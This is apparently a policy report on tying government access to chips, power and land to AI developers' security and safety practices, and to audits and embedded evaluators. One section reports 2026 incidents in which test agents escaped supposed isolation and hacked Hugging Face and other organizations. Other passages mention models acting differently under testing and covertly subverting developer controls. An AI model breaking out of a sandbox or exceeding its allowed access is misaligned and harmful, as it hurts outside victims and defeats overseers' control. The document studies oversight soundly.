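The usual way to check a chip's location is to measure signal delay. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the signal covered at most 200 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 100 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make the signal travel faster. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, found the method harder to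 fool than GPS, and feasible and fairly cheap to add through software.

CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says a chip can be located to within about 50 miles. That is precise enough to detect a chip's move from Malaysia to Shanghai, but not across the strait to Singapore. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it.

Few trial results are public. Nvidia has built optional software that would estimate a chip's location from its delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Nvidia had shown the software privately but had not yet released it. Customers would install it themselves, so a smuggler could leave it out unless a license required it. With that requirement, a chip that didn't respond would at least give inspectors a reason to visit.

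A more serious weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and put it in another device near the server. That device could then respond in place of a chip on another continent. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Nobody appears to have published a trial on thousands of exported chips whose owners had a reason to cheat.

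### Tests, audits and safety cases

Testing a model before release is the most familiar safety practice, and an outsider can repeat some of the tests. But Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise long before then, while a company uses a model internally. These risks can depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently.

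Audits examine the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an audit takes a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on the company's statements. At the second, auditors spend months interviewing staff, reading internal documents and repeating some of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues thought this level could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment. The upper two levels are meant to catch deliberate deception through methods such as continuous monitoring and surprise inspections, but were not yet feasible.

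Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments in December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Assessments were done once, on models that companies kept changing, and evaluators depended on the developers' goodwill. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard to show what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. A government could reduce this financial dependence by choosing the auditor itself, or by refusing to accept one with financial ties to the company.

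A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. A government could require one before any training run above a certain size. A safety case is most useful as a condition when it makes claims that evidence could disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's claims. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo is examining the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use.

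An inspector can easily confirm that a safety case exists, but judging whether it is right takes expertise that few people have, and the developer knows far more about the evidence than the inspector does. Apollo warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions about development. A government would therefore need to specify what happens when evaluators disprove a claim. Biden's order on federal sites did not do this for its model evaluations.

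### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) describes the terms. The six team members have company computers, office space and internal tools. Employees can share information with them except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories but can't veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The article adds that evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier still need its approval to publish.

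OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

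Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

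Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

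A condition that required only "embedded evaluators" would reward both companies equally. To be useful, it would have to specify what evaluators can see, how long they stay and what they may publish, and it should probably also specify how many there are. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He sells security services, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute. METR also isn't fully independent, because developers give it access and free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research*.

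### What the 2026 incidents would have breached

In an attack from July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had joined the attack.

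Other disclosures followed. Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's agents had also hacked an Australian government website, ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The Hugging Face attack would not have put OpenAI in breach of most of the nine conditions. There is no sign that anyone stole OpenAI's weights or moved its chips. The agents were OpenAI's own, so staff vetting and customer checks were irrelevant. A duty to test models before release would not have helped either because, as Apollo points out, the problem arose much earlier in development.

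Whether OpenAI complied with an incident-reporting condition would have depended on when the deadline was counted from. With three days from discovery, OpenAI could have reported on July 23, ten days after the attack ended, and still complied. If the three days had been counted from the attack itself, the deadline would have passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. The condition would also need to define an incident. California alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, ITPro reports. The allegation is unproven, but the definition would need to make clear whether all 80 count.

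A safety case would probably have contained the false claim that the test environment was isolated. An auditor might have found the flaw if the audit had covered test environments. Evaluators with access to the monitoring records might have noticed the agents' behavior within days. Instead, the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. A data center operator that had signed a federal lease would probably have seen only network traffic.

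Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a review of how they used AI internally in February and March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small unauthorized deployments, though not very robust ones. The review did not predict the Hugging Face attack, but it identified the general danger, which shows that evaluators can learn useful things about a company's internal practices before something goes wrong.

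The incidents also suggest a more direct condition, that agents under test must be able to reach outside systems only through approved channels. An inspector could place a harmless target on the internet and try to reach it from inside the test environment. The check would reveal little about the model, and failure would be obvious. A company could still cheat by isolating only the environment it shows the inspector, so the government would need records of where else the company runs its agents.

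### Whether to start with security

In May 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, urged the Department of Energy to prioritize security when choosing data center sites. Its *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) recommended controls that go beyond commercial standards. Security is an attractive starting point because inspectors already know how to examine locks, logs and networks, and because many safety measures depend on it. According to the Security Level 5 Task Force, strong security could also help contain a model that escapes its developer's control and buy time for research on making models behave as intended.

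The objection is that a developer could satisfy every security condition and still create most of the danger itself. Brundage and colleagues treat theft and sabotage as one of four kinds of risk that audits should cover. The others are deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the model, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Apollo is most concerned with models that covertly work against their developers. The Hugging Face attack supports the objection because the harm came from a model in its developer's possession.

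The two sides disagree partly about what governments would do after setting security conditions. If they add safety conditions once inspectors have gained experience, starting with the easier security conditions does little harm. If they don't, they will have given developers chips and land in return for security alone. So far, governments have mostly stopped at security. The chip rules and the current federal leases set security terms and never added model testing. Biden's order included both from the start but never produced a lease.

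The claim that only security can be inspected is also weaker than in 2024, because METR has reviewed internal practices at four frontier developers, and Anthropic has agreed not to veto what METR publishes. A government could now require that kind of access, along with tests of whether agents can escape. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit that would reliably catch a company deceiving its auditors, so a government could not yet require one.

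## How developers obtain chips, power and land without the government

A developer will accept inspections and audits only if the government's offer is better than what it can get elsewhere. Inside the United States, it can buy land from private owners, and it doesn't need a license to buy chips. The largest developers have also begun to generate their own electricity, though they still need permits from states.

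### Land

The three largest AI data centers in operation are all on private land. None of the five that Epoch AI expects to be the largest once complete is on an Energy Department site.

Private sites can also come with buildings. xAI, now part of SpaceX, put both of its Memphis data centers in existing buildings, according to *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* by Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), who write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers. SpaceX began building its first data center on empty ground in March 2026, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected it to reach 450 to 500 MW in about five months. The federal site at Paducah will take until 2031 or 2032. Unless counties ban data centers much more widely, land alone gives the government little to offer developers in exchange for security and safety practices.

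### Power

On-site gas plants are the main private substitute for a grid connection. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for such plants at AI data centers and estimates that on-site plants will power about 3 gigawatts of American computing capacity by the end of 2026. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run 1.4 gigawatts of computing on more than 500 gas engines, without a grid connection.

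Their firm sells this data to the industry, and orders can fall through. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) cites a lower forecast from S&P Global of 22 to 32 gigawatts of on-site generation by 2030. Even that amount would supply about a quarter of new data center capacity.

The equipment varies a lot in price and speed. The figures for small turbines and engines come from Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, and the others mostly from Rabobank:

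| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Time to get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it | $3,000–4,000 | As little as 90 days |
| Gas engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |
| Small gas turbines | $1,500–2,000 | 12–36 months |
| Large, efficient gas plants | $2,300–2,500 | 3–7 years |

Some of these prices are already out of date. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, reports that average turbine prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. He says the wait for a large turbine is more than five years. To get one sooner, a developer can buy another customer's place in the manufacturer's queue. Holbrook and colleagues report that in one sale, the buyer paid 46% more than the original price once all costs were counted.

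Rabobank estimates that on-site electricity costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. Part of the difference pays for spare engines, since the grid isn't available as a backup. But power makes up only 10 to 15% of a data center's total cost, so even paying $165 would raise the total by roughly a tenth. Developers can also save money by tolerating more outages. Meta aims to keep many of its AI data centers running only 99% of the time and gives them no backup generators, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026).

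Buying from an existing power plant avoids the wait for turbines, but it takes electricity from other customers, so regulators scrutinize these deals. In May 2026 the Texas utility commission approved a deal between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. In an emergency, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup power, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

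Batteries can only supplement other power sources because they typically store two to four hours of electricity, too little to run a campus through a long outage. They mainly absorb sudden changes in demand. At xAI's first Memphis data center, power use jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wore down the turbines until the company installed batteries.

### Permits for on-site power

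A gas plant needs an air permit, usually from the state. Under federal rules, most plants of the kind data centers use face a full review, with air modeling and public comment, if they could emit more than 250 tons of any one pollutant a year. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant with good pollution controls reaches that threshold for nitrogen oxides at about 259 MW. A 1,000 MW plant would emit almost four times the threshold.

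Oracle tried to stay under that limit at Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico for OpenAI. The original plan divided the power supply into two plants, and the application for one capped its nitrogen oxide emissions at 248.9 tons. State officials said they could not enforce a cap so close to the limit. The applicant lowered both plants' caps to 245 tons, but after about 7,000 public comments it withdrew the plan and switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less. New Mexico's supreme court halted the new permit proceeding in August 2026 and refused in September to let it resume.

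The campus also needs a gas pipeline that FERC must approve. The pipeline missed its contractual date in August, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027.

Permitting is far easier in Texas. One company applied to build a 560 MW fuel-cell plant there, paid a $900 fee and received authorization 26 days later. A developer can also build its own pipeline within the state without FERC approval, though it may need federal permits to cross water.

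### Chips

For developers building in the United States, the problem with chips is supply. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google had the most, mainly because of its own TPUs. Other developers can also use TPUs. Anthropic committed in October 2025 to use up to one million of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

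A company that designs its own chips depends less on Nvidia but is still subject to export controls, which depend on a chip's performance regardless of who designed it. A TPU shipped to Riyadh can need a license just as an Nvidia chip does.

A developer that rents computing capacity gets chips, power and a building at once. SpaceX can deliver large amounts of capacity in three to five months, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, and its contracts with Anthropic and Google allow cancellation on 90 days' notice. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that an ordinary rental costs about $12 billion per gigawatt a year, but that large blocks of capacity available soon cost up to $50 billion.

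Chinese chips are a poor substitute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its output could stay around 1% through 2028 if it used only Chinese memory. The think tank CFR reaches a similar figure for 2026 even assuming that Huawei makes two million chips. The market research firm DIGITIMES gives Chinese companies a larger share of the world market, about 13%, but it appears to count chips rather than computing power, and Chinese chips are less powerful.

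Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950PR, performs up to 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (2026). The formula in US export rules gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

Most of these chips go to Chinese customers, so a Gulf operator that rejected American terms would struggle to buy enough of them for a large campus. An American developer has no reason to want them. Foreign buyers therefore have much worse alternatives for chips than American developers have for power or land.

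### xAI's campus in Memphis

xAI built its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in 122 days in 2024. It rented gas turbines mounted on trucks, which spared it the wait for both new turbines and the grid. At Colossus 2, it took six months to install about 200 MW of cooling, while SemiAnalysis says that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI needed 15 months for similar work. By November 2026 the campus had 946 MW of computing capacity.

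The computers are in Tennessee, but the power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on a former Duke Energy site that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. This made Mississippi responsible for the air permit instead of Shelby County, which had handled the turbines at Colossus 1. Because the new turbines stayed on trailers, Mississippi officials treated them as temporary and let them run for up to a year without an air permit.

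The state's permit board approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines in March 2026. Roughly 20 turbines were running by then, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The state and the Environmental Protection Agency had checked the plant's expected effect on air quality.

The civil rights group NAACP and two other groups appealed that permit in April. The NAACP also sued xAI over the turbines the company had installed without a permit. The NAACP alleges that at least 27 of them could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the amount that triggers a full review, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

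The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case because the military uses xAI's models, including for targeting in Iran. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that the judge refused, calling the national security concerns irrelevant to the case. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were mobile and needed no permit.

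The case continues, and the judge has not yet decided whether to order xAI to stop running the turbines. In August the company promised to replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). Colossus 2 therefore depends on its permit surviving the appeal and on the court letting the unpermitted turbines run until the new plant is ready.

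xAI did not escape public approval, but it had more than a year of electricity before a court rejected its legal argument. The federal government also took its side without publicly asking for anything about its models in return. A company that gets such help for free has less reason to accept conditions for it.

### When a developer walks away

A developer accepts an offer if

V − C > O

where C is the cost of complying with the conditions. Here V is the value of a campus with the government's help, and O is its value without that help. Suppose a large developer wants a 1-gigawatt campus, and public help would open it six months earlier. The example rests on these assumptions:

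- The capacity is worth $12 billion a year, the ordinary rental price.
- Running the campus costs $2 billion a year. About $1.4 billion of this pays for 1.2 gigawatts of electricity at $130 per megawatt-hour, and the remaining $0.6 billion is a guess.
- The campus opens in 24 months with public help and in 30 months without it.
- Construction, chips and power cost the same either way, and the chips are ready when the power is.
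- The developer counts its income over the next five years and ignores interest.

The campus earns $10 billion a year after running costs. With public help it operates for 36 of the 60 months, so V is $30 billion. Without help it operates for 30 months, so O is $25 billion. The developer accepts conditions that cost less than $5 billion and rejects them if they cost more.

That limit assumes that only the government can provide the six months. If the developer could save the same time by buying earlier delivery slots for its generators, it would refuse any conditions that cost more than the premium for those slots. A power plant for a 1-gigawatt campus costs about $5 billion, so a 46% premium on the whole plant would put the limit at $2.3 billion.

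| Change to the example | V | O | Highest acceptable C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $30 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| Developer can buy the six months | $30 billion | $27.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Capacity is worth $50 billion a year | $144 billion | $120 billion | $24 billion |
| Same, and developer can buy the six months | $144 billion | $141.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Public site opens in 36 months | $20 billion | $25 billion | None |

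More valuable computing power gives the government more leverage only if nobody else can save the developer time. If the public site opens later than the private one, the developer will turn it down even if the government attaches no conditions. If the campus took about five years, as at Paducah, it would earn nothing in the period counted.

Security conditions on one campus might well cost less than these limits. Safety conditions could cost more because they can affect a developer's models wherever they run. If the developer already had 5 gigawatts of computing and the conditions cut its income from all of it by 10% for one year, they would cost $5 billion, enough to cancel the whole benefit of the new campus.

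### A smaller developer

Suppose a smaller developer wants 50 MW. On the same assumptions, its campus would earn $500 million a year. An on-site power plant would cost about $250 million, and the developer may be unable to borrow that much. Holbrook and colleagues describe a common deadlock in which lenders want a creditworthy customer with a long contract, customers want a firm date, and the builder needs money for equipment before it can commit to a date.

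If the developer has to wait four years for the grid, the campus would earn $500 million (O). With public help, it would open in two years and earn $1.5 billion (V). The developer would therefore accept conditions costing up to $1 billion, or two-thirds of V. The large developer's limit was one-sixth of its own V, even if it could not buy the time elsewhere.

Two things weaken the comparison. The smaller developer might rent capacity instead, though renting 50 MW that is available soon could cost up to $2.5 billion a year. Some compliance costs, such as redesigning a network or setting up a vetting program, also don't shrink in proportion to the size of the campus, so the smaller developer may find the same conditions harder to afford.

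The current federal program also excludes it, because 50 MW is below the program's 100 MW minimum. The program therefore offers help mainly to companies that could manage without it.

### Why the most important developers may be hardest to persuade

A safety coalition most needs the developers that train the most capable models. These companies, or the partners that build for them, can usually pay for on-site power, buy chips in bulk and choose which state to build in. A safety condition could also affect more existing business at these companies than at others. An offer with demanding terms would therefore tend to attract developers with poor alternatives and leave out those whose models pose the greatest risks.

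OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on companies that own more, but they can choose among those companies, so they would still have computing power if one operator refused federal terms.

A good counterargument is that developers want more capacity than they can get, so a public site may add to their private campuses rather than replace one. If the developer in the example could not build the campus without public help, O would be zero and it would accept conditions costing up to $30 billion.

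That depends on what limits the developer. If the developer is short of turbines or chips, it can put the ones it has on a private site, and O stays high. If it has the equipment but nowhere to connect or run it, the government has much more leverage. American developers seem closer to the first situation, at least while states such as Texas approve on-site plants quickly.

### Whether any large campus escapes public approval

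Supporters of conditional access can reply that every large campus needs some public approval, however rich its owner, and the evidence supports them. On-site gas plants need air permits, and so do fuel cells. The utility AEP Ohio needed both an air permit and separate state siting approval for its 73 MW fuel-cell installation at an Amazon data center site in Hilliard, Ohio, and the city appealed the air permit. Colossus 2 and Project Jupiter both ended up in court.

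But states grant most of these approvals, and developers can choose which state to build in. If a Mississippi board had refused xAI a permit because of its model testing, the state would probably have lost the plant to another state. The board would also have needed a new law to refuse on those grounds, since an air permit depends on pollution.

The federal government could prevent developers from avoiding rules by choosing a more lenient state, because the Clean Air Act applies in every state and FERC must approve interstate pipelines. Neither power covers how a developer handles its models, so Congress would have to add that requirement. Developers would then have to meet it whether or not they wanted anything extra from the government, which is closer to regulation than to a reward.

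## Why conditions weaken once access has been granted

A developer that accepts conditions in return for chips, power or land has less reason to keep to them once it has what it wanted. Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) describes a similar change in mining and oil, where the stronger bargaining position passes from the company to the host government once the company has invested. Such a deal is called an obsolescing bargain because its terms lose force as one side's bargaining power falls.

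### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries, and it has skills that the host government lacks. The government therefore has to offer good terms, such as low taxes. But the company can't move a mine once it is dug, so the government can then raise taxes, demand more or take over the mine. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, give two more reasons why the company's position weakens over time. The mine may earn far more than anyone expected, which makes the original deal look too generous, and local firms may learn to do the company's job.

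Vernon returned to the idea in a 1998 book. According to *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000), he summed up the host government's attitude after a company had invested as "What have you done for me lately?"

His theory helped explain why developing countries nationalized so many foreign mines and oil companies in the 1970s. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, notes that governments have seized foreign investments in mining and petroleum more often than in other industries, relative to the size of those sectors. One proposed reason is that these projects have high sunk costs, which the company can't recover by leaving.

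### When the government delivers first

With conditional access, the government often hands over the license, permit or site first, while the developer's obligations run for years. The government can still punish a breach, but shutting down a data center may cut off its own agencies from AI models they use. The Justice Department cited the military's use of xAI's models as its reason for siding with the company in the turbine lawsuit.

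Of the resources it can grant access to, the government keeps the least leverage over exported chips, because they are in another country. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, written soon after the May 2025 agreements, noted that the United States could limit later licenses if a Gulf state broke the terms. But a Gulf government could also freeze its payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips.

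Federal land is closer to Vernon's original case. A lessee may spend billions of dollars on a building it can't move, and the government still owns the ground under it. The lessee then has at least as much to fear from a change of terms as the government does.

### Why the pattern fails in some industries

Later researchers found that Vernon's pattern often did not hold outside natural resources. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Host governments could gain power where the technology was mature, but where it kept changing, the bargain weakened very slowly and companies could gain power over time. A government that wants a company's future technology has a reason to keep treating it well. Factories also tend to be smaller and easier to move than mines, and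 their know-how is harder for local firms to copy.

The Mexican government had the most power over foreign carmakers before they entered the country, because they wanted access to Mexican buyers, according to a 1979 study by Bennett and Sharpe that Eden and colleagues summarize. After entering, the carmakers gained power as they built ties with local suppliers and distributors. This is the closest precedent for conditional access, since the government controlled something the companies wanted and lost leverage by granting it.

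Even mining companies could protect themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott recovered nearly the full value of its investment because it had built alliances in Chile and abroad. Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing. Oil companies can also regain power. States that took over oil fields later had to invite foreign companies back on terms that favored the companies, according to a book review published by the CAIA Association, a professional body for investors.

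Investment treaties have since made it harder for governments to rewrite contracts. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* concludes that governments must therefore get the original terms right. The advice also applies to conditional access, because a government will struggle to add a condition after the chips have arrived.

In most of these cases, the side that supplied something the other would need again kept its bargaining power. This helps the United States with foreign chip buyers, who will want the next generation of chips, but much less with an American developer that already has its campus and electricity supply, particularly if federal agencies want that developer's next model.

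### A model of delivery in stages

Suppose the government offers a developer help worth $4 billion, and the developer promises to follow security and testing rules for four years. The example uses invented numbers:

- Following the rules costs $300 million a year.
- If the developer breaks them, inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it that year.
- A developer that inspectors catch pays a penalty of $200 million.
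- The government can't take back help that it has already delivered.
- The developer cares only about money and ignores interest.

If the government delivers everything at the start, breaking the rules saves $300 million a year and costs an average of $100 million in penalties (0.5 × $200 million). The developer therefore breaks them every year. In general, it keeps its promise only if

q × F ≥ c

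where q is the chance of detection, F the penalty and c the yearly cost of compliance. Here the penalty would have to be at least $600 million.

Now suppose the government delivers $1 billion of help at the start of each year, and ends the agreement if it catches a breach. The developer can work out what to do by starting from the last year:

- **Year 4.** It has no more help to lose, so it breaks the rules. After the average penalty, the year is worth $900 million to it.
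- **Year 3.** A breach would put both the penalty and year 4 at risk, at an average cost of $550 million (0.5 × ($200 million + $900 million)). That is more than $300 million, so it keeps its promise.
- **Years 1 and 2.** It has even more to lose, so it keeps its promise.

The government can fix the problem in year 4 by delivering each part at the end of the year, after an inspection. A breach in year 4 then costs an average of $600 million (0.5 × ($200 million + $1 billion)), and the developer complies throughout. The results are much worse if inspectors catch only 10% of breaches:

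| When the help arrives | 50% chance of detection | 10% chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at the start | Breaks its promise every year | Breaks its promise every year |
| Four parts, at the start of each year | Keeps it in years 1–3 | Breaks it every year |
| Four parts, at the end of each year | Keeps it every year | Keeps it only in year 1 |

Delivery in stages therefore still requires both good inspection and a government that carries out its threats. If inspectors caught half of all breaches but the government acted on only a fifth of those, the developer would behave as if the chance of detection were 10%.

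### Remedies and their limits

The reported plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 chips a year would have allowed delivery in stages. The first license under it covered only data centers run by American companies and included no chips for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. The United States gave up the option of staging G42's shipments when it released the company from licensing in July 2026. According to The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump’s Gulf AI Deals*, Washington gave away all of its leverage. Staged delivery also stops providing leverage once a buyer has as many chips as it wants.

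**Default clauses.** A lease can say which failures count as a breach and what the penalty is. An 1857 American oil lease let the landowner end the lease if the lessee delayed the work, according to Oil and Gas Journal's *International Petroleum Agreements-1*. For a finished data center, a smaller penalty such as losing a deposit is more believable than eviction. In the example with deliveries at the start of each year, a deposit of just over $400 million would be enough to make the developer comply in year 4.

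When a license expires, the company has to ask for renewal, whereas revoking a permanent license takes a decision that officials may prefer to avoid. Expiry can stop new shipments, but it doesn't bring back chips that have already arrived. An agency may also renew the license automatically once many customers depend on the site.

If a government demands repayment, a developer can return a grant but not a six-month head start, so the contract would have to put a price on that time in advance. Officials can also waive repayment later, as in Intel's case.

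Chips fail, and new generations soon outperform them. If the record for computing capacity at one site kept doubling every seven months, a campus that held the record and then received no more chips would have only a sixteenth of the new record after 28 months. Foreign operators' need for spare parts and new chips gives the United States continuing leverage over them, though they can stockpile parts, and Chinese chips may eventually become a better substitute.

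Hydra Host's *Advancing American Interests with GPU Exports to the Middle East* claims that the company's data center software raises an immediate alert if someone disconnects a chip from its approved site. Hydra Host sells this software, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. Even if the alert works, the government must still decide how to respond. A chip that stopped working unless its authorization was renewed would enforce the terms more directly, but hackers might learn to trigger the lock, and foreign buyers might avoid chips that the US government could switch off.

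### How the government changed Intel's terms

Governments can also go back on a deal. The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidizes semiconductor factories in the United States, and in November 2024 the Biden administration awarded the chipmaker Intel up to $7.865 billion under it. Intel would receive the money as it met milestones such as finishing construction or reaching production targets, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. The contract also had repayment clauses and required Intel to share unusually high profits. It therefore resembled the strictest design in the model, where the recipient performs first and gets the benefit afterward.

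This protected the government but left Intel exposed. Intel had received only about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when President Trump attacked the CHIPS Act and his administration held back the rest while it sought new terms, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, which summarizes WIRED's reporting. By August Intel had spent at least $7.865 billion on the projects and its revenue was falling, which put it in much the same position as Vernon's mining company.

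On August 18, 2025, a Commerce Department lawyer offered to release Intel's grant money in exchange for about a tenth of the company. According to Intel's notes, he warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." Intel signed four days later, and its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated the same day, sets out the terms. The government would pay $5.695 billion early and another $3.175 billion for work under Secure Enclave, a program that supports chipmaking for the government. In return for this money, which it had already awarded as grants, the government would get up to 433.3 million shares at an average of $20.47 each.

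The deal also freed Intel from many of its obligations, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27 and a press release from Intel:

| Dropped | Kept |
| --- | --- |
| Project milestones | Limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries |
| Sharing of profits above set levels | Limits on research and licensing with certain foreign entities |
| Workforce rules beyond what the law requires | A ban on spending the awards abroad or on dividends and share buybacks |
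| Repayment and profit-sharing clauses tied to the first $2.2 billion | Limits on sales of control to prohibited buyers |

The Commerce Department gave up its conditions on what Intel would build and took shares in the company instead, though it may still be able to demand repayment if Intel breaks the obligations in the right-hand column. An administration could trade away a developer's safety conditions in the same way.

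An Intel shareholder is suing the board for allegedly giving in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that some negotiation took place and that the deal made the remaining grants available immediately. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*).

By August 2026, Intel's shares had risen 378% above the price the government paid, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Government Reportedly Won't Participate In INTC's First Stock Sale Since 1971*. That gain gives the government a reason not to enforce the remaining terms strictly, since a large repayment could reduce the value of the shares it holds.

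Commerce has since required shares from the start. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent to give seven chip companies a combined $874 million in return for minority stakes, as Nazzaro (2026) reported in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*. Those companies could at least consider this requirement before they accepted, whereas Intel learned of it after spending the money. Senator Todd Young, who drafted the basis of the CHIPS Act, had said of the Intel deal that the law was never intended for the government to take major stakes in companies.

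### Whether a developer would invest in compliance

Intel warned its investors that Commerce could amend the share agreement on its own to comply with later federal laws, that a court or another part of the government might find the deal void, and that enforcing a contract against the government is uncertain. A frontier developer would face similar risks, and recent policy reversals offer little reassurance. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule two days before its main compliance date, and Trump revoked Biden's order on federal sites after six months. An operator that had paid early for the Diffusion Rule's audits would have lost its expected reward and been worse off than one that had waited.

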